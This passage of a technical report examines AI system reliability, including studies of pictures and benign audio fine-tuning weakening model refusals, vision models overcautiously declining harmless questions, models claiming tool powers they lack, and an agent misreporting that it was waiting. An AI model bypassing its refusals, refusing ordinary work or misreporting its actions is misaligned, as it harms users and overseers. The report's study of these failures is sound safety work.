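These figures come from a software model and pictures with artificially reduced contrast. The chip gave the same answers as the software on all 639 original test pictures, which confirms that it computes correctly but doesn't show that the detector would reach 78% with its own camera on a real street. The correction also works best on low contrast. Averaged over nine camera effects, including blur and noise, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 76.9%. It made results slightly worse on pictures that already had full contrast, so Mali bypasses it for photographs sent from a computer. An operator who changed the camera would need to check whether the correction still helped.

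The detector can also handle doubtful input by reporting "not sure". It gave a definite answer for 40% of the original street photographs, and 44 of those 46 answers (95.7%) were right. This is a small sample, and Mali chose the limits for "not sure" using ordinary photographs, so they may not suit the flat ones.

### Letting the model choose the exposure

Stretching the contrast can't bring back detail that the sensor never recorded. Changing the camera's settings before taking the picture sometimes can. Automatic exposure aims for pictures that look good to people, and a model may do better with different ones. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, propose a method called Lens, in which the camera takes several pictures with different settings and a classifier labels each one. Lens keeps the picture with the highest confidence:

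confidence = the largest probability that the classifier gives to any label

If the classifier labels a dark shot "frog" with 40% confidence and a brighter one "frog" with 85%, Lens keeps the brighter shot. The method needs no retraining and no correct labels. But classifiers can be confidently wrong, and Lens would then keep the misleading shot. Still, Baek and colleagues found that more confident answers were more often correct.

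Lens was tested on ImageNet-ES-Diverse, a collection of 192,000 photos made for the purpose. Each of 1,000 printed pictures was photographed 32 times under each of six lighting conditions, with 27 manual settings and 5 automatic shots. According to the paper, Lens improved accuracy by up to 47.58% on this collection and an earlier one, and good camera settings can make up for a 50-fold difference in model size.

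In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) checked whether Lens would still perform best if someone else took the photos. They picked 20 of the 1,000 source pictures at random, printed them again and photographed them in four ways, with a small or large print and with or without zoom. They kept the same 27 manual settings but used their own camera and five light levels. The table gives average accuracy across 12 classifier versions, and its first row uses the originally released photos of the same 20 pictures.

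| Photos | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |

Lens led automatic exposure by 20.6 points on the original photos and trailed it by 0.6 to 1.6 points on the new ones. The new differences are too small to show that automatic exposure is better, because each classifier was tested on only 100 cases (20 pictures under five lights) and all 12 classifiers used the same photos. Lens still did better with four or five of them in each new set-up.

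The disappearance of Lens's 20.6-point lead over automatic exposure is much harder to attribute to chance, because both comparisons use the same 20 source pictures and Lens won for all 12 classifiers on the original photos. Lens scored about the same on the original photos (49.0%) and the small prints (52.3%), while automatic exposure scored nearly twice as high on the small prints. Lens had looked good mainly because automatic exposure did so badly on the original photos. Even on those photos, one fixed setting would have slightly beaten Lens, though it could only be identified in hindsight.

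It is unclear why automatic exposure did so badly. Yuan and colleagues observe that the original automatic shots are dark and blurry, and suggest that the camera may have set its exposure for a frame that was mostly white paper, leaving the small picture in the middle too dark. But their own small prints also sat on a large white page, and automatic exposure worked well on those. The two cameras may measure light differently. Print quality and lighting could also explain the result, but the team tested none of these explanations.

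The size of the print mattered more than any method of choosing the exposure. With automatic exposure and the same camera, lights, classifiers and source pictures, the score was 32 points higher for the large print than for the small one. The effect depended heavily on the classifier. Between the small print and the large zoomed one, scores rose from 20% to 71% for ResNet-50, an older and fairly small classifier, and from 89% to 95% for DINOv2-g, a much larger model.

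Printed pictures are unusual subjects for a camera, so the team also tested four real objects: a toy-sized dog, two cars and a frog. Under three lighting conditions, automatic exposure scored 62.5% and Lens 51.4%. Each classifier saw only 12 cases, so one case changes a classifier's score by more than 8 points. The test shows that Lens can also fail to win on real objects, but it is too small to rank the two methods.

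The last column of the table suggests that better camera control could still help a lot, though a real method could not reach the full gain shown there.

The column reports the result for the best of 27 shots, chosen with knowledge of the right answer, so even a weak classifier has many chances to be right by luck.

In physical benchmarks, the printer, paper and framing are part of the input path P, so a score measured with one set-up is an estimate for that set-up. Yuan and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers report these details and test several set-ups before declaring a winner. They could not fully reconstruct the original procedure because the published description doesn't explain how the pictures went from file to print. The same caution applies to the phone study, where all five phones photographed a screen. A company interested only in its own product's performance can avoid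 much of this problem by testing with its own camera, as a later section explains.

### Why a picture can weaken refusals

Many open models that accept pictures combine a finished language model with a separately trained vision encoder. The developer joins the two with an adapter, a small network that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can use in place of words. The developer first trains the adapter alone on captioned pictures, then trains the combined model to follow instructions about pictures.

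The caption training rewards the adapter for producing picture vectors that lead to the right caption, even if they don't resemble word vectors. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) reports that in LLaVA v1.5, an open model of this type, picture vectors were more than 30 times as far from word vectors as word vectors were from each other. The distance between picture and word vectors is called the modality gap.

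The language model learned from text to refuse harmful requests. If picture vectors put it in a state that its safety training never covered, it may refuse less often, whatever the picture shows. This would explain why, in earlier studies that Yang and colleagues cite, even a blank or irrelevant picture could lead a model to answer a harmful request that it would refuse in plain text.

Yang and colleagues compared LLaVA v1.5 with Vicuna, a text-only language model, on seven sets of harmful requests. They also tested a repaired version of LLaVA, described below, but did not test blank pictures. The figures below are the shares of unsafe answers on three of the sets and the average for all seven.

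| Test set | Text only | With pictures | With pictures, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text with a related web photo | 26.1% | 68.3% | 52.0% |
| Harmful text with a picture altered to weaken safeguards | 26.1% | 59.1% | 48.0% |
| Harmful request written inside the picture | 0.5% | 59.0% | 58.8% |
| Average of all seven sets | 12.4% | 50.4% | 44.8% |

The rise from 12.4% to 50.4% doesn't isolate the effect of adding a picture, because in four of the seven sets the harmful content is in the picture, so the text-only model can't have had the same input. The web photos allow a fairer comparison because the harmful text stays the same. With those photos, the rate rose from 26.1% to 68.3%. But they show something related to the request, which may itself affect the answer.

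LLaVA has also had training that Vicuna lacks, which could have weakened its refusals with or without a picture. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes weakened refusals mainly to this training, because learning to follow instructions about pictures makes a model more inclined to comply in general. Running LLaVA on the same requests without a picture would help separate the two explanations.

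Yang and colleagues give two kinds of evidence for the modality gap. The first is that models with a larger gap gave more unsafe answers, with a correlation of 0.71 after full training and 0.78 when the gap was measured before the instruction stage. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they describe comparing only five models, and with so few a correlation needs to reach about 0.88 to meet the usual standard for statistical significance.

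The better evidence is the repair, called ReGap, because it changes the gap directly. It adds a penalty to the caption training:

total loss = caption loss + α × gap loss

The gap loss is the average squared distance between the vectors for a picture and those for its caption, and α keeps it from outweighing the caption loss. With this penalty, the average rate of unsafe answers fell in all three retrained models, by 5.6 points for LLaVA, 8.9 for ShareGPT4V, and 24.3 for MiniGPT-4, which the team could test on only three of the sets. LLaVA's scores on ten ordinary picture tests fell only slightly on average, though the drop was 2.6 points on a test of reading text in pictures.

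The paper's headline figure of 16.3 points for LLaVA comes from the web photos, the test set with the best result. The average improvement closes only about 15% of the gap with the text-only model. Combining ReGap with an encoder trained to resist tampered pictures lowered the average to 33.5%. This is still well above the text-only average of 12.4%, so the paper's claim that such combinations match text-only safety is wrong.

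ReGap made almost no difference when the harmful request was written inside the picture. The model then has to read the request from the image before it can refuse it, and bringing the vectors closer together evidently doesn't ensure that it will. So the modality gap probably explains part of the loss, but there seem to be other causes. ReGap also has to be applied during caption training. When the team applied it in the later instruction stage, the unsafe rate on the web photos fell only from 68.3% to 67%, so it offers little to someone who has downloaded a finished model.

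### Newer models

LLaVA v1.5 dates from 2023, so its rates are a poor guide to a model released in 2026. Pictures may still matter, though. In the earlier example, Sonnet 4.6 did crime-related spreadsheet work only through a graphical interface, which a model usually receives as screenshots. But the interface also gave it different tools, and tools alone can make a model refuse less often.

An operator can test how pictures affect a particular model's responses to harmful requests by sending the same requests with no picture, a blank picture and a related picture. The blank picture is a control, like a no-op tool. Any change it causes comes from using the image encoder at all, and any further change with the related picture comes from what that picture shows.

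Models can also err in the other direction and decline harmless questions about a picture. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three open models ordinary questions about photographs, such as whether an object was present. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B, the newest of the three, had answered everything without the instruction. With it, the model declined 28% to 56% of the questions, depending on the question set. LLaVA v1.6 declined only 3% to 13%. (The paper's table prints these as fractions under a percent sign. They can't be percentages, because 0.03% of 2,000 questions would be less than one question.)

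To test whether the models had stopped using the picture, the researchers corrupted it and measured how much the score of the reply's first word changed. The score changed even when the model declined to answer, so the picture still had an influence. This doesn't quite show that the model had the answer, since that first word was the start of a refusal. Stronger evidence comes from a second experiment, in which suppressing an internal pattern linked to refusal led the models to answer again. However, the study counts an answer as lost whether or not it was correct, so some of the lost answers may have been wrong.

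### Harmful requests by voice

Some systems transcribe speech and give the language model only the text, which loses the speaker's tone and may introduce errors. Others feed the output of an audio encoder directly to the language model, so both the wording and the sound of a request may affect the answer. Roh and colleagues studied three open models that take audio this way: Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni.

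As released, these models mostly refused harmful spoken requests. They gave harmful answers to between 0.2% and 7.7% of requests in one test set and between 3% and 14% in another. Their refusals came from safety training on text, so that training can carry over reasonably well to another kind of input. The tests differ too much from Yang's to show that audio encoders are safer than vision encoders, but they do show that connecting an encoder doesn't have to ruin a model's refusals.

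However, further training on harmless recordings, such as a company might use to adapt a model to its customers' accents, often made all three models more likely to answer harmful requests. The effect varied with the model and the recordings, and in a few cases refusals became slightly more common. The audio encoder stayed fixed during this training, so the change must have occurred in the language model. Roh and colleagues found that the retrained models still represented the requests as harmful internally but refused less often, much as other models do when they have tools. A written safety instruction in the system prompt brought harmful answers back to nearly zero.

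After retraining an audio model, a company should therefore repeat its refusal tests with spoken requests. Roh and colleagues made their harmful requests with text-to-speech software, so their tests did not include microphone recordings, background noise or the variety of real voices.

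## What is an interface mismatch?

An interface mismatch is a difference between what a channel delivers and what the model was trained or configured to receive. The zebra-crossing detector described earlier had one, even though neither the camera nor the network was broken. Mismatches also occur with tools and harnesses, where they can be harder to spot because the input is text that looks normal.

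### Mismatch, fault, weakness or attack

A failure counts as a mismatch if the channel delivers what its maker intended and the model does the task properly when the same information arrives in the expected form.

A faulty tool does not meet the first condition. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes a code-running tool that never finished and blocked everything after it, so no model could have used it. A weak model does not meet the second condition, because it gets the task wrong however well the input is presented. Unlike malicious input, a mismatch can occur without anyone trying to make the model misbehave, so a filter for hostile text would probably miss it.

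If a tool's description doesn't match what its code does, the developer may be hiding something or may have forgotten to update the description. For this reason, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) does not assume bad intent.

A channel may also suit one model and not another. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* points out that an MCP server has no information about which model it is serving, so it sends the same tool descriptions to all of them. OpenAI advises developers to put examples in these descriptions, but warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse.

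### Five kinds

In a format mismatch, the information arrives in the wrong form. MCP has a flag for reporting errors, but many servers report them as ordinary text and leave the flag off. Microsoft's researchers collected 5,983 unflagged results from test calls, and GPT-4.1 classified 3,536 of them (59%) as describing errors. A harness that relied on the flag would treat these results as successes.

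In a mismatch of meaning, the data has the right form, but the two sides of the interface interpret it differently. *HALLPERM* (Alam, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) discusses tools that accept settings their schemas don't mention, and gives `units` as a harmless example. It is harmless for permissions, but a model that doesn't know the unit can badly misinterpret a number.

A quantity mismatch occurs when a model receives too much or too little input. The tool with the longest average output in Microsoft's survey returned 557,766 tokens per call, more than fits in GPT-5's context window.

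A timing mismatch occurs when a model gets the right tool or input at the wrong time. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) tests models that are offered tools too early, such as `update_event` before the model has looked up the ID of the calendar event it needs to change. Tools can also become available too late. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) lists 16 cases of faulty tool registration, a category that includes registering tools at the wrong time or in the wrong order.

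A version mismatch appears when one side of an interface changes and the other doesn't. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that finds train tickets by station name or station code. An updated description added that another tool could look up the codes. With the new description, a model planning a trip from Beijing to Shanghai looked up codes first and searched only between two stations, so it missed other trains. Its score fell from a perfect 10 to 5, although both versions of the tool worked.

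These kinds overlap, since an update can change the format, meaning, quantity or timing of what a tool delivers.

### A thermometer changes units

Imagine a model that controls a greenhouse. Its instructions are to turn on the heater below 10 °C and open the vents above 30 °C. A tool supplies the temperature:

```
{"temperature": 2}
```

The schema requires only that `temperature` be a number. One winter day, the company behind the tool switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, where

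F = 1.8 × C + 32

| True temperature | Tool's new reading | Correct action | Model's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 35.6 | Turn on the heater | Open the vents |
| 20 °C | 68 | Nothing | Open the vents |
| 35 °C | 95 | Open the vents | Open the vents |

On a night just above freezing, the model lets in cold air. It won't turn on the heater until the true temperature falls below −12.2 °C, where the tool reads 10.

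The reply passes every format check because it is still valid and still contains a number under the right name. On the cold night, it would also pass a check that readings lie between −40 and 60, which would raise an alarm only once the greenhouse was warmer than 15.6 °C. The tool is working, since 35.6 is the correct temperature in Fahrenheit. Opening the vents would be right at 35.6 °C, so the mistake doesn't clearly show that the model is weak. A very careful model might flag such a high reading on a January night, but the reply doesn't indicate that the unit has changed.

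A known-value test would catch the problem. With the sensor in melting ice, the tool should return 0, but now it returns 32. An operator who can't reach the sensor could compare its readings with a second thermometer. Either test has to call the live tool. Many software tests use saved replies to run faster, and those would keep passing because the replies are still in Celsius. The operator also has to repeat the test after the tool goes into service, since it would have passed before the switch to Fahrenheit.

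Including the unit in every reply would make the mismatch easier to prevent, because the harness could then convert the number or reject it. This works only if the company updates the label when it changes the unit.

### Tool-space interference

Tools or agents that are reasonable on their own can make a system less effective when they are combined. Microsoft Research calls this "tool-space interference." For example, a programming system might reach GitHub, a site that stores code, through a web browser, a command line or an MCP server, and it has to choose among them at every step. If it switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version, so the system may go on to edit the wrong one.

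The researchers examined 1,470 MCP servers in 2025 to see how common the conditions for interference are. They found 775 tools that had the same name as another tool, and 32 servers had a tool called `search`. Some software stops with an error when two tools have the same name, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each name to avoid the clash. Prefixes don't help much with similar names, such as `web_search`, `search_web` and `websearch`.

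Most servers offered four tools or fewer, but the largest offered 256 and the next ten offered more than 100 each. At the time, OpenAI accepted at most 128 tools and recommended fewer than 20. Of the 1,312 tools that the researchers could call successfully, half returned responses averaging 98 tokens or fewer, while 16 returned more than 128,000, enough to overflow GPT-4o's context window in a single call. Newer models with windows of a million tokens could hold most of these responses, though this would cost money and probably reduce accuracy.

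The survey shows how often the conditions for interference exist, but not how often they cause failures. Two tools called `search` are harmless unless someone connects both of their servers to the same model. Many popular servers also require a login, which limited the tests. Even so, Easterbrook and Payne sensibly recommend in *Tool-space Interference* that server developers offer few tools, keep responses short and report which models they have tested.

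### How many tools should a model see?

*HumanMCP* (2026) measures how the number of available tools affects tool selection. Three small models each received 500 requests and had to pick the right tool from lists of different lengths.

| Model | 10 tools | 50 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 97.8% | 91.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.4% | 93.6% | 88.2% |

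A drop of about 10 points means that the models picked the wrong tool roughly six times as often. The paper also ranks the three models by how well they perform with long lists, but their drops differ by only one point, which could easily be chance. All three are old models, and current ones may handle 100 tools much better.

Some evidence suggests that the problem persists in newer models. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to decide how many tools to show for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time with these lists, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. When the right tool was present but a search program had not ranked it first, the difference was larger, 76.8% against 60.9%.

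However, a short list may leave out the right tool. On a benchmark with 3,251 tools, the variable lists included the right tool for 61.9% of requests and the five-tool lists for 64.7%. On another benchmark, with 370 tools, variable lists averaging about seven tools included it nearly as often as lists of 50 (90.3% versus 90.8%).

Similarity between tools may matter as much as their number. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that expanding a scientific toolset from 100 to 500 tools didn't reliably help and sometimes reduced accuracy. It attributes this to near-duplicates, such as two heat calculators with slightly different assumptions. A near-duplicate can push the right tool out of the search results, or make it harder for the model to choose correctly when both appear. Longer lists usually contain more near-duplicates, so HumanMCP's results can't separate the effect of similarity from the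 effect of number.

### When the tools change

A toolset can also change after an operator has tested it. Liu and colleagues traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 versions and found that developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

To measure what such changes do, they had a model edit the code of 123 servers in 11 ways, such as adding a tool, removing a parameter or rewording a description. Each round made one change, and another model checked that the altered tools still worked. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks using the original servers, the servers after three rounds of changes, and the servers after five. A judge model rated how well they completed each task from 1 to 10. These are four of the results.

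| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

Scores fell for nine of the twelve models. The other three improved slightly, and all had started with fairly low scores. For GPT-5.4 and the two Claude models, planning errors and reasoning errors each rose by roughly 35%, while badly formed calls and wrong choices of tool did not increase significantly. Checking that each call was valid would therefore have missed most of the increase in errors.

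Liu and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle to adapt to changing tools is doubtful, because a model receives the current schemas at the start of each task. It has no old version to unlearn unless it encountered the original servers in training. A simpler explanation for the lower scores is that the tasks suited the original tools. The team wrote the tasks for those servers and kept only the ones that looked solvable with them, so almost any change might have lowered the scores.

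A second experiment supports this explanation. The team gave the same three models 50 real older versions of the servers, and scores fell by 12.3% for GPT-5.4, 11.7% for Sonnet and 4.1% for Opus. These drops were about as large as those with the altered newer tools, though older versions may also lower scores because they lack useful features. A score measured with one version of a server is a risky estimate for another version.

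The drop in score also depended on the kind of change. Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 on average, and rewriting a tool's description lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, which fits the evidence that extra tools make a model's choices harder.

### Permissions missing from the schema

A server may accept settings that its schema doesn't list. To study this, Alam and colleagues wrote six tool descriptions, five of them for tools with dangerous hidden settings. For example, the file tool had an undocumented option to delete files, and the code tool had one to switch off its sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. They gave sixteen models requests that called for these hidden settings. In half of the runs, the system prompt told the models to try their best even if the schema lacked the necessary option. In the other half, it prohibited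 undocumented settings.

Models seldom guessed the hidden settings. They used a dangerous one in six of 768 runs (0.78%), all by three fairly small open models. Alam and colleagues report that the stricter prompt reduced such use by about 35%, but six cases are far too few to support that.

Much more often, the reply described powers that the tool call didn't have. When asked to run code outside the sandbox, Llama-3.1-8B made an ordinary call and wrote that the code would run outside, though a real server would have kept it inside. This is the reverse of the GAP cases described earlier, where models refused in text while attempting a forbidden call.

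The study finds such claims in 66% of runs and calls them unsafe intent. That figure is probably too high. For the code tool it was 100%, even though the models had instructions in half of those runs to tell the user if the task was impossible. It would be surprising if none of the sixteen models ever did so, and the measure may have counted some refusals as unsafe intent when they mentioned the sandbox.

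The tools had no working server behind them, so the study can't show how much harm the calls would have done. But an operator can guard against such calls without relying on the model, by having the server reject every setting that its schema doesn't list.

### The harness as an interface

A shared harness may suit one model better than another, partly because of the format it uses for tool calls. Many harnesses have the model write each call as a structured record in JSON format, while others let it write a short program that makes the calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compared these methods on the same tasks. Writing programs raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 10.6 points, and 11 of the 14 models did at least as well with programs as with JSON. But on tasks that required several calls in parallel, writing programs lowered accuracy by an average of 14.1 points. Some of the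 performance loss from the calling procedure discussed earlier may also come from an unsuitable format.

The effect can be larger in long jobs. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), letting DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking call tools from programs raised its accuracy from 10.7% to 30.7% when the description of its working environment was 128,000 tokens long.

A harness also determines what the model can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and remember them. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model's scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation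 so the model can continue it.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of reasoning effort. With effort held equal, the Provider Adapter added 35.9 points at maximum effort and 45.1 at high effort. The maximum-effort run also cost less with the adapter, at $17,332 instead of $26,098. Because the adapter changed two things at once, these scores can't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from compaction.

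OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for both settings in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so this was a mismatch in the strict sense. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

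People disagree about which figure describes the model. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the same settings as its products, because those best predict real performance. ARC Prize values the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games through it. ARC Prize now reports both results, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses.

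The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more sceptical. It argues that an assembled system earned the 99.9% score, while OpenAI sells a model. It also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

The objection to the comparison is right, but the distinction between a system and a model is no reason to prefer the lower score, because Astra's 62.7% also came from a model inside a harness. The Next Web itself notes that any developer can use the features behind the higher score. The Standard figure is better for comparing Astra with models tested in the same way, while the Provider Adapter figure is better for predicting how Astra will do on similar tasks in a product that keeps its reasoning and uses compaction. A developer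 whose software discards the reasoning between requests should expect a score closer to the Standard figure.

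## Why can't component scores predict the whole system?

An operator who builds a system from parts often has a score for each part. For example, the retriever may find the right passage for 95% of questions, and the model may answer 90% of questions correctly when it has that passage. Combining these scores can give a badly wrong forecast for the whole system because many pipeline effects are non-linear. This means that several changes together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, or that the output doesn't change in proportion to the input. Four mechanisms can cause this: compounding, thresholds, interaction and feedback.

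### Compounding

Errors compound when a task needs every one of its steps to succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that n steps all succeed = pⁿ

At 99% per step, a 50-step task succeeds about 60.5% of the time, because 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the task length at which the success rate falls to s:

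task length = ln(s) / ln(p)

If errors are independent and a single error fails the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% per step, it has the same chance on a task of about 138 steps. This half-point improvement would barely show on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task the model can complete half the time. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the same reasoning and splits a long task into the smallest possible steps to lower the error rate of each.

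The formula assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant, and that a single error ruins the task. Without independence, the per-step success rate only loosely constrains the success rate of the whole task. If each of fifty steps succeeds 99% of the time, the task could succeed anywhere from 50% of the time, if no run contains more than one error, to 99% of the time, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of runs.

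Real errors do seem to cluster. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests to simulated web services, both as single subtasks and as chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would pass 35% of 20-subtask chains, but it passed 72.7%. Across all the models, the pass rate on 20-subtask chains was 74.4%, compared with a predicted 41.4%, after the team excluded two groups of tasks with many chains that no model could pass.

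One explanation is that a model that can handle the early part of a chain can usually handle the rest. But the grading also contributes to the gap. The benchmark checks only a chain's final result and the earlier steps that result depends on, and the median successful run made 14 calls for 20 subtasks. Models could skip some of the work that the separate tests had scored, and the study's results don't show how much of the gap this explains.

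The formula also fails when a system can correct its own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simple model of a 100-step run. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. About 10% of runs survive if errors are never repaired, compared with about 60% if a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. The probabilities are invented, but they show how heavily survival depends on recovery, which single-step tests don't measure.

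Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of real multi-agent systems, in which several models share a task. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. The agents did not undo the damage in any of the runs. The sample is a poor basis for estimating how often agents recover, because it contains only failures, and a run that recovered would usually have succeeded. The labels also came from another language model, Claude.

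A good fit with the compounding formula is weak evidence that errors compounded, because one can always find a per-step reliability that matches the final score. On questions about program code, *Less Is More* (2026) found that Qwen 72B scored 25.0% as an agent with tools and 58.3% in a simpler design. The paper suggests that errors compounded over the agent's 4.8 steps on average, and notes that 90% reliability per step would give about 59%. For compounding alone to produce 25.0%, reliability would have to be about 75% per step, which nobody measured. The paper acknowledges that its experiment didn't isolate compounding as the cause.

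### Thresholds

Many parts of a pipeline turn a number into a yes-or-no decision. If a filter blocks every request that scores above 0.50, a rewording that adds 0.03 to the score will block a request that was at 0.48 but not one that was at 0.20. The effect on the whole system therefore depends on how many requests lie just below the cut-off, which an average score doesn't measure. In the same way, the refusal threshold described earlier can turn a modest change in a model's internal readings into a large change in refusals.

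Retrieval systems often have a cut-off too, and discard passages whose similarity to the question falls below it. *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption in RAG* (2026) varied this cut-off for Llama 3.1 8B on 2,606 questions. Raising it to 0.68 made no significant difference to accuracy, and raising it to 0.78 improved accuracy by a relative 1.7%. At 0.88, another 0.10 higher, accuracy fell by 71.3%, from about 24% to about 7%. An operator who had tested only the first two settings would have had no warning of this drop.

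### Interaction

Two changes interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Suppose an operator replaces both the search engine and the harness, with these hypothetical results.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old search engine | 90% | 87% |
| New search engine | 88% | 70% |

The new search engine alone costs 2 points and the new harness alone costs 3. If the effects simply added up, the two together would cost 5 points and the system would score 85%. It scores 70%, and the difference is the interaction:

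interaction = 70 − 88 − 87 + 90 = −15 points

This could happen if the new search engine returns longer passages, with the key sentence near the end, and the new harness cuts long passages short. Either change alone would do almost no harm. An operator who tested them separately would probably approve both, even with larger samples. Multiplying the two relative losses instead of adding them also predicts about 85%, so the choice of arithmetic doesn't explain the gap.

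Earlier results in this report also involve interactions. Retrieved pages raised compliance with harmful requests only when the pages were relevant to the request, and the size of each part of the tool-use tax may depend on the order in which one makes the changes.

### Feedback

In a system with feedback, the result of one step becomes part of the input to the next. If a search for John Smith returns a page about the wrong John Smith, the model may include that man's employer in its next query and get more pages about him.

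Sinha and colleagues studied feedback with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

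To find out why, the team replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They judged each new answer only on whether the model had added the latest number correctly, so an earlier wrong total didn't count against it. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors rose, and history length can't explain the drop because it was the same each time. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Earlier errors may therefore cause fewer new ones in current models that reason before each answer.

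Tool calls show a similar pattern. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) compared runs of the same model on the same task and identified the calls that successful runs had in common. After a call outside this set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. Lee calls this a causal mechanism. Comparing runs on the same task rules out differences in difficulty, but one misleading tool result could also cause several unusual calls in a row. Lee also reports that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the middle of the task raised their success rate by 8.8 percentage points.

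Sometimes a false belief persists for the rest of a run. Wang and colleagues describe an agent working in a simulated company. It had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, but it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different person. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

### Twenty edits to a document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how damage to documents accumulates over a long job. They collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation, and wrote pairs of editing instructions in which the second undoes the first, so a perfect model would restore the original. For example, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger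 in date order.

The team tested 19 models on ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits. Each edit took place in a fresh session, so the damage passed from one edit to the next only through the document. After each round trip, a program written for the document's field compared the document with the original. It ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g, but penalised wrong amounts, such as 800 g.

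The table shows the share of the document that five of the models preserved. The third column is a forecast that assumes every round trip preserves the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20, forecast | After 20, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
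| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

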